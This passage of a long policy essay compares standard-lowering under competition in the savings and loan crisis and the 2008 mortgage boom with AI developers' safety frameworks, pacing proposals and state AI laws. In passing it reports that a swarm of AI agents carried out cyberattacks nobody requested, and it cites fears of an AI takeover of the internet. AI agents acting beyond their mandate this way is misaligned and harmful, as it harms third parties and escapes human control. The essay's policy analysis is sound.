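Thrifts had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than those mortgages earned. They lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent.

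A separate public fund insured the thrifts' deposits. By a later estimate, closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost the fund about $25 billion, but it had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also expected the losses to disappear once interest rates fell. Regulators therefore cut the capital requirement from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 3 per cent and made it easier for thrifts to appear to meet it. For example, a thrift that took over another with loans worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000 could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported under the regulators' rules.

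Congress meanwhile raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let thrifts lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. It also phased out the ceilings on deposit interest rates, a tool that Hellmann and his co-authors later favoured.

The economist Edward Kane called the insolvent thrifts zombies. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) wrote that leniency had divided the industry into "the living and the living dead". He and others describe how insolvent thrifts could harm sound competitors, much as gambling banks harm prudent ones in Hellmann's model. An insolvent thrift needed cash to cover its losses and to gamble, so it offered savers more interest. Sound banks and thrifts had to match the rate or lose deposits, and their lower profits gave them a reason to look for riskier loans of their own.

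### The Texas premium

The problem was worst in Texas. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. Empire and other Texas thrifts paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks on large deposits. Rosenblum, in *Deposit Insurance and the Credit Shortage in Texas* (1989), wrote that some troubled institutions were offering up to several percentage points more than the yield on US government debt.

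By the late 1980s, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts in Texas had to pay an extra half a percentage point or more on deposits, which bankers called the Texas premium. Suppose a sound bank has $100 million in deposits, pays 8 per cent on them and earns 9 per cent after its other costs. Its profit is $1 million. A half-point premium cuts that to $500,000. To recover the difference, the bank needs borrowers who will pay half a point more, and they are usually riskier.

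Some of the premium may have come from the collapse in oil prices in 1986, which gave depositors with more than $100,000 reason to worry about any Texas bank. But the premium peaked in mid-1987 and shrank as regulators began to deal with the worst thrifts. By the end of 1989, deposits cost Texas banks only 0.08 percentage points more than banks elsewhere. The FDIC reports that premiums fell quickly once regulators had the money to take over insolvent thrifts, which is good evidence that those thrifts had been keeping premiums up. *Real Interest Rates and the Savings and Loan Crisis* (1991) offers preliminary evidence that thrifts competing for funds also pushed up the yields on government debt.

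Sound thrifts paid in another way too. Carron (1989) told the US Senate that their insurance premiums had risen by 150 per cent.

### Copying, and harm without copying

Thrifts also matched their competitors' looser terms on loans to property developers. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. Instead of collecting these from the developer, a thrift would lend $1.28 million and take the interest and fee out of the loan. It could count the fee as income immediately, and the developer could not miss a payment before the loan ended because none was due.

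Bank examiners told the FDIC that borrowers could start bidding wars between banks and thrifts, and that banks began to imitate the thrifts' terms, including letting developers put in little of their own money. The FDIC's history calls this a "contamination effect". The evidence is mostly supervisors' recollections, but they had read the loan files.

A careful bank could also suffer without lowering its standards. Hugh McColl, who ran the bank NCNB, said that a neighbour's poor lending policy "can cause oversupply of space and crush even your wisest decision". If reckless lenders finance too many office buildings, the buildings that secure a careful bank's loans lose value too. A bank that keeps its standards may therefore lose business and still end up with riskier loans. By contrast, the camera company that refused to sell recordings lost customers, but the cameras it had already sold did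 not become worse.

The FDIC thinks the bank failures of the 1980s would have happened even without the thrifts. Banks were already moving into commercial property lending because large companies had started to borrow from investors instead, and the thrifts made the property boom bigger.

### How many of the gamblers were desperate

Many insolvent thrifts did not gamble. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?* (Kane and Yu, 1994) cites Benston and Carhill, who found that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks and concluded that leniency had paid off for taxpayers. Kane and Yu dispute that conclusion because they estimate that the cost of delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989. *Moral Hazard and Texas Banking in the 1920s* cites mixed evidence from Barth and Bradley, who found that insolvent thrifts expanded their commercial mortgages faster than solvent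 ones, but that thrifts in general made little use of their new powers.

Some of the worst gamblers were new thrifts that had never been in trouble. Regulators licensed nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986. Under the rules of the early 1980s, an owner who put in $2 million could build up $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year. The owner had no old losses to recover, but could keep the profits of a gamble and leave most of the losses to the insurer. The constraint link explains the zombies' behaviour well, but insured deposits and thin capital explain the behaviour of both the zombies and the new thrifts.

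State governments also loosened their rules in response to a rival regulator, the federal government. Between 1980 and 1982, many of California's largest thrifts switched from state to federal licences, which cut the assets under state supervision from $82 billion to less than $30 billion. California then lowered a public minimum standard by allowing the thrifts it still licensed to invest in property without limit. Other states passed similar laws, and the FDIC notes that observers have attributed this "competition in laxity" to states' wish to keep the thrifts and the fees they paid.

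### The cost of waiting

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) counts 1,043 thrift failures between 1986 and 1995 and puts their total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry the rest. The FDIC's earlier history gives a total of about $160 billion.

Either figure is about six times the $25 billion that closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983 might have cost. The delay explains only part of the difference, because property prices later collapsed and some thrifts that were sound in 1983 also failed. But thrifts made many of the bad property loans after 1982, using insured deposits that closed thrifts could not have taken.

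Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, argues that officials put off admitting a loss because admitting it damages their careers, while leaving it to a successor does not. His example is Home State Savings Bank in Ohio. State examiners discovered the bank's dangerous dealings with a securities firm in 1980, when the losses were still small, and recommended strong action. Successive superintendents let the dealings continue. In 1985 the bank lost $145 million, more than enough to bankrupt the state's insurance fund.

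### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In the mortgage boom before 2008, the two dominant companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lost market share to rivals with riskier products and then moved into riskier products themselves. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors will be paid. *The Role of the GSEs and Housing Policy in the Financial Crisis* (Jaffee, 2010) describes them as having a public mission to support the mortgage market and a private incentive to maximise profits. The companies could borrow cheaply because investors assumed that the government would rescue them.

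This structural advantage made it hard for anyone else to compete for ordinary mortgages. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, describes how Wall Street instead concentrated on mortgages that the two companies could not buy because the loans were too large or too risky. The risky ones included subprime loans and "Alt-A" loans, which went to people with good credit but had other weaknesses, such as little proof of income.

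This fits part of the claim, since private firms took up the riskier business, where they did not have to compete with government-backed firms. But the private firms were not struggling. Investors around the world wanted securities that looked safe and paid a little more than government debt, and Wall Street made a great deal of money supplying them.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's combined share of mortgage purchases fell from 57 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2006. DS News reported testimony from two former Fannie Mae executives that the company's own share fell from about 40 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. In June 2005, Fannie Mae's staff gave a presentation on the "strategic crossroads" the company faced. The company could keep its standards and continue to lose business, or "meet the market where the market is". Daniel Mudd, its chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission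 (2010) in an interview that the gap between Fannie Mae and the market was a reason to buy loans that were less traditional.

Courthouse News' *Ex-Fannie Mae Execs Say Competition Led to Crisis* reported that Mudd and a colleague gave the same explanation in public. By then they had a motive to blame Wall Street, because the government had taken control of the company in September 2008. The presentation is much better evidence, since staff wrote it for internal use three years before the collapse. Like Google's slides of May 2008, it comes close to direct proof of matching.

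The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the two companies "followed rather than led Wall Street and other lenders". It said they bought riskier loans to regain market share, to satisfy investors who expected growth, and to secure generous pay for executives.

Fannie Mae also wanted to expand when competitors were not taking its business. After private lenders retreated in 2007, it asked its regulator to lift a limit on its mortgage holdings. Its chief executive, Daniel Mudd, presented this as a way to steady the market, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that executives also saw a chance to charge higher fees with less competition.

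### UBS tries to catch up

The Swiss bank UBS was behind its rivals in bond trading and took large risks to catch up. It lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. According to its April 2008 report to shareholders, an outside consultant had compared its investment bank with larger competitors and advised it to fill the gaps in its business, including in subprime mortgage securities.

UBS listed this growth plan as one cause among several. Its risk controls were weak, and its traders could borrow from the rest of the bank so cheaply that they made money just by holding mortgage securities that paid slightly more. When UBS set their bonuses, it did not distinguish between profits from skill and profits from cheap funding.

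The UBS case supports the risk-taking link but not the constraint link. UBS was one of the world's largest managers of private wealth and could have remained a smaller bond trader indefinitely. Its managers behaved rather like the finance professionals who took more risk after seeing a league table that had no effect on their pay. Its structural advantage, cheap funding, made the losses larger. UBS was copying the leaders' business, so its case is no evidence that any leader lowered its standards because of a weaker rival.

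### Lenders that led and lenders that held back

The largest mortgage lenders also loosened their standards. The option ARM, an adjustable-rate mortgage, let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the shortfall to their debt. Golden West, a Californian thrift, had made such loans for decades and kept them instead of selling them to investors. Its borrowers faced a sharp rise in payments only after ten years, or when the debt reached 125 per cent of the original loan. Washington Mutual and Countrywide offered versions in which payments could rise sharply after five years, or when the debt reached 110 per cent of the original loan.

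In 2003 Washington Mutual was the second-largest mortgage lender, just ahead of Countrywide, which took first place the following year. The two were close rivals, and in Cabral and Anderson's model both players may take risks when neither is far ahead. But Washington Mutual's own research suggests that its motive was simply profit. In a 2003 study, the bank called option ARMs "our most profitable mortgage loan" and found that few customers asked for them. Countrywide was pursuing what its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, called "market dominance".

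Mozilo warned senior managers in emails in 2004 and 2005 that these loans could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe". He said that speculators should go to other banks, and told the head of Countrywide's bank to slow its growth if it couldn't find enough good loans, but growth did not slow. Countrywide sold or securitised 87 per cent of the mortgages it made between 2002 and 2005, so other people would bear most of the losses on those mortgages.

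Wells Fargo refused to make option ARMs. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Countrywide and Washington Mutual were tough competitors, and said of the decision, "we did lose revenue, and we did lose volume". A large bank could therefore refuse to match its competitors, at least on one product. But Wells Fargo still made many other high-risk mortgages, so it is not an example of a lender that kept its old standards.

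Golden West's caution was not enough to protect its loans once the market changed. Its losses had been low for years but rose steeply after another bank, Wachovia, bought it in 2006 and house prices fell. Other lenders' mistakes can ruin a careful lender's loans, as McColl had said of office buildings.

### The dispute over housing policy

Four of the ten commissioners disagreed with the majority. Three thought many causes had interacted, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed the government. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to meet official goals for lending to people on low and moderate incomes. Wallison argued that they and others with similar obligations had to compete for the same borrowers, and that this competition lowered standards and fed the housing bubble.

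R Street (2016), a think tank critical of the commission, shows that the share of the two companies' loan purchases that had to meet the main goal rose from 40 per cent in 1996 to 55 per cent in 2007. If Wallison is right, Fannie Mae would have bought many risky loans even without rivals, and the 2005 presentation explains less about those purchases than it seems to.

The majority replied with data on loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660. Of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed, 6.2 per cent were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 per cent of those in private securities. Wall Street's buyers had no housing goals to meet, yet they moved into the riskiest loans first. The goals may well have increased Fannie Mae's purchases, but they do little to explain those of its private rivals.

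### Who would bear the losses

In both crises, the people taking the risks expected others to pay for much of the damage. Savings banks had deposit insurance, and Fannie Mae's investors counted on a rescue. Mortgage lenders sold their loans, so a good loan became "one that could be sold", as a former fraud specialist at the lender New Century put it. Staff received bonuses for each year's loans long before anyone knew whether borrowers would repay them.

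These incentives affect a leading firm as much as a lagging one, which is why Countrywide could behave much like a weaker lender. Being behind strengthens the incentives when a firm has little left to lose, as with the insolvent "zombie" savings banks, or when its managers have promised to catch up, as at UBS.

### Minimum standards after the crises

In 1989 Congress abolished the thrifts' insurance fund and created an agency that could close or sell failed thrifts but not keep them going. *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Sharma, 2022) measured the effect by comparing shareholder-owned thrifts with depositor-owned ones. Shareholders now stood to lose everything in a failure, while insurance still protected depositors.

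The shareholder-owned thrifts moved towards safer assets relative to the others, although their construction loans rose slightly. Sharma estimates that, if rescues had remained possible, they would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Congress also tightened other rules in 1989, which would bias the comparison if they affected the two groups differently. Even so, this is rare evidence that ending rescues makes surviving firms more careful.

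A 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls and normally to close it before the capital is gone. Regulators also limit the interest that weakly capitalised banks may offer, which directly addresses the zombies' main effect on their competitors. The results have been mixed. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office found that every bank that underwent this process for lack of capital after 2008 and then failed still cost the insurance fund money. Capital figures often reveal trouble late, because a bank may not record a loss until long after making the bad loan.

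After 2008, international rules raised the minimum shareholders' money a bank must have from 2 to 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and added a further buffer. Since 2014, US mortgage lenders have also had to check that borrowers can afford to repay. Lenders get more protection from lawsuits on loans that meet stricter conditions, such as a ban on letting the debt grow. These mortgage rules largely removed the advantage of selling option ARMs, for both leading and lagging lenders.

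*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) estimates that the rule eliminated 15 per cent of large mortgages to people whose debt payments would take up a high share of their income, and reduced the amount borrowed by 20 per cent of the remaining customers. The paper also estimates that the same limit would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. For several years, the rule was less strict for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy.

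Regulators have since loosened some standards. In November 2025, US agencies relaxed a rule that requires the largest banks to hold a minimum amount of capital regardless of how safe their assets are. The change took effect in April 2026. The agencies estimated that it cut the capital these banking groups must hold by less than 2 per cent overall, but by much more in their deposit-taking subsidiaries. They argued that the old rule had discouraged banks from holding government debt. Because the change benefits the country's largest banks, it was not a concession to struggling firms.

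In November 2025, Fannie Mae, which is still under government control, also removed its minimum credit score of 620 for loans that its software assesses. The software continues to consider a borrower's credit history, and lenders must still check that the borrower can repay.

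## AI companies' written safety rules and the outside rules they face

Regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold, but AI developers have mostly written their own safety rules. Some of their safety frameworks include a clause on what the developer may do if a competitor is less careful. These clauses are useful evidence about whether developers match less careful competitors, because the companies wrote them before they had a particular decision to defend. But the clauses were written for the public, so they deserve less weight than a private document such as Google's slides of May 2008. Most of the clauses depend on who has a very powerful model or will soon have one, so the relevant measure is capability.

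### From a rogue state to any competitor

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back more dangerous models until it had the protections those models required, even if that meant pausing. There was an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but competition from an ordinary business rival would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

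In October 2024 a new footnote made the exception much broader. It now applied if any developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

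This is an argument from marginal risk. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, and a second raises it to 5.5 per cent. The second company adds only half a percentage point, although its model would have been just as dangerous as the first if released alone. The first company has little reason to improve its protections, because attackers could switch to the second model. Each company can truthfully say that it adds little risk, even though the total stays high.

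The 2024 revision otherwise kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February.

### Version 3.0 and the dispute over it

Since February, the policy has separated the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

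The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could take over most AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should make the same case about its own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic could carry them all out and still be unable to make the case it recommends.

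Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain or improve them, including the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". The July version repeats this statement.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave his reasons on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not, although the policy had always been open to revision and had already mentioned careless competitors. Anthropic's announcement added that the highest levels of protection would be very hard for a single company to reach, and that the political climate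 had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics saw the revision as an example of the decline that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid, because a company known for its caution had withdrawn its strongest promise before any competitor forced it to. The promise was valuable to other companies because it was unconditional. If every developer will pause only when the others do, each can wait for someone else to go first. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

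Both sides have a point, but the revision is not a clear case of matching. Anthropic did not name a competitor whose practice it was adopting, and by its own account no competitor had yet created the problem. It changed its policy because of what it expected others to do, much like the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that gives up its restraint because it expects its rival to keep racing. Competition was only one of the reasons. A promise to protect a model against a determined state would be a problem even for a company with no competitors if no company knows how to do it.

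Anthropic has also narrowed its rules for reasons unrelated to competitors. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its main security standard to guard against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the relevant dangers came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who might steal a model.

### What Anthropic promises in three situations

An appendix to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out Anthropic's commitments in three situations. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

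If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay development and deployment as long as necessary. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A leader often can't be sure how far behind its competitors are. As worded, Anthropic's commitment to wait doesn't apply when its lead is in doubt. A secretive competitor could therefore release Anthropic from the commitment even if that competitor is far behind.

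Anthropic commits to meeting or exceeding its competitors' safety standard, and to delaying until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If even one of these competitors can't make that case, the commitment does not apply. This is close to the claim that the weakest firm sets the standard for everyone.

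**A competitor has a better protection.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has significantly reduced one of the risks Anthropic prioritizes, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay a model. This commitment applies to models of any capability. It is the only one of the three that an ordinary improvement by a lagging firm could trigger.

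None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless competitor, the case in which Armstrong's model predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to be more careful than the appendix requires.

Small changes in the definition of a highly capable model also matter. In July Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If AI tools doubled what researchers achieve while a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would stay the same, and neither of the first two commitments would take effect unless the tools could also replace the whole research staff. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

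### Clauses at other developers

OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under four conditions, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
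4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards above its competitor's level, but lets them fall most of the way there. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a careless competitor's scored 30, the fourth condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 31. Preventing most of that drop depends on the third condition, under which OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful.

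The second condition means any use of the clause should leave a public record, and OpenAI is not known to have announced any such use. The clause may not last in its present form. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had introduced new safety practices because of the potential cybersecurity risks of Astra, a coming model. OpenAI was then voluntarily slowing a release, the opposite of what the clause allows.

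Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, saying that its own use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do society little good unless everyone adopted them. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its protections stronger than its competitors' or to announce a change.

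Meta's framework of February 2025 applied its most serious level of risk to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model may no longer be unique. A requirement might then stop applying without Meta having to lower it in response to a careless competitor.

These clauses show that several large developers expected to reconsider their standards if a competitor fell short, but not that any developer has done so. The clauses apply whether the careless competitor is struggling or rich.

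### A lead as a time limit

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

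He proposed independent evaluators inside each frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

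Amodei also wrote in the essay that the slowdown could last no longer than the American lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects that had not slowed down would then pull ahead.

Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of a careless competitor, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the leader stops for four months to make its models safer, it is still two months ahead when it resumes. If the work takes nine months, the competitor catches up after six and is three months ahead by the end, so the company that skipped the safety work has the most capable model. The table shows how the result changes if the companies behave differently.

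| What the companies do | Leader's lead after four months of safety work | Leader's lead after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, competitor continues | 2 months | −3 months |
| Leader continues at half speed, competitor at full speed | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| Leader stops, competitor continues at two-thirds speed | 3.3 months | 0 |
| Both stop | 6 months | 6 months |

By going at half speed, the leader can finish nine months of work and stay ahead, but this helps only if its models do not become too dangerous in the meantime. Slowing the competitor, for example by restricting its supply of chips, also gives the leader more time. Only a rule that stops both companies leaves the lead unchanged.

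Stopping also uses up a company's lead, so a second four-month stop would leave the leader two months behind. If Anthropic considered two months the smallest significant lead, the first commitment in its appendix would cover the four-month stop but would lapse less than halfway through the nine-month one.

This is the same relationship as in Armstrong's model, where the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. The matching link can therefore work through pace. The second-placed competitor's speed limits the leader's caution, even if the leader never copies any particular practice and the competitor isn't desperate.

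The argument depends on how large the lead is and how much it matters. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. More computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it becomes more valuable as AI gets better at research. If Parrack is right, the leader that was three months behind after nine months of safety work could catch up in another six by advancing one and a half times as fast as its competitor. Parrack considers ways this could fail, including that chip export controls could collapse or that China could pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

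Others think the lead is far too short to rely on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the example, they think the safety step takes years rather than nine months, so only the bottom row of the table works.

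### Whether one company can slow down alone

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the leading developers were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development.

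OpenAI made the same point on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI argued that a developer holding back by itself can lose ground, and that common rules would let each company know what the others have to do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.)

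Both companies nevertheless slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models in September. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

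These steps are evidence against the strong version of the argument, that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible, but they were small. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. They think a permanent 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A company that accepts a delay of this size might still refuse one long enough to lose its lead.

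Amodei also claims that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The mechanism is plausible, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

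He adds that this "race to the top" works better for a company in the lead, although being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. In his view, a leader with higher standards than its competitors can still make the industry more dangerous by moving quickly.

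### Finding a limit that everyone can measure

As in *Racing to Ruin*, a common limit works only if each company can quickly tell whether the others are observing it.

OpenAI proposed to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a first limit until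 they could monitor their models well enough. OpenAI did not specify exactly where that limit should be or how a developer would show that its monitoring was good enough.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with two objections. First, each company uses its own code for the test, so a score of 0.76 at one company can't be compared with 0.76 at another. Second, the measure covers only the first stage of training. Companies could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both scored about 0.904 on the measure but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index.

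Kaplan's second objection resembles the problem with the New York emissions tests, where garages could erase fault codes and still satisfy the rules. Limiting one measure gives companies a reason to make progress in other ways, and a company that is behind has the most to gain from finding them.

Amodei proposes independent evaluators with almost the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them, and who might hope to be hired by the company, are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

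Karpf also points out that Anthropic, which he considers the current winner of the AI race, wants the government to require practices that it already follows. Such a requirement would burden Anthropic less than its competitors, much as Apple's tracking prompt put little burden on Apple. A rule that benefits the leader can still make the industry safer, but that benefit is a reason not to let the leader write it. Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was more suspicious. Berkowitz reports that Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were just a bid to capture the regulators.

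### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Five sets of outside rules matter most for frontier AI developers. They differ in whom they cover and in whether they set a standard or only require a company to follow its own.

| Rule | Legal force | Whom it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
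| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect in January 2027 | Large developers | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties since August 2025 and fines possible since August 2026 | Anyone supplying a sufficiently powerful model in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | A detailed way of complying with the Act |
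| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that agree to it | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If it changes the framework significantly, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

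SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. A developer could include a clause like OpenAI's, lower its safeguards to match a competitor's, publish its reasons and still comply. The law can therefore reveal this kind of matching but not prevent it. Because it penalises companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

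Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaching the policy, including its commitments about competitors, would therefore not automatically violate the law.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, so the fine alone would rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a model a month earlier. The damage to the company's reputation might be larger.

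The revenue threshold also creates a gap, because a company that earns less than $500 million does not need a framework, though it still has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. A company with a very capable model, little income and impatient investors could fall into this gap, and that is the kind of lagging firm that appears most dangerous in the formal models. The threshold makes little difference for a developer that belongs to a large group such as SpaceX, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

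The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 came closer to a public minimum standard, because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

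### Rules that reach companies of any rank

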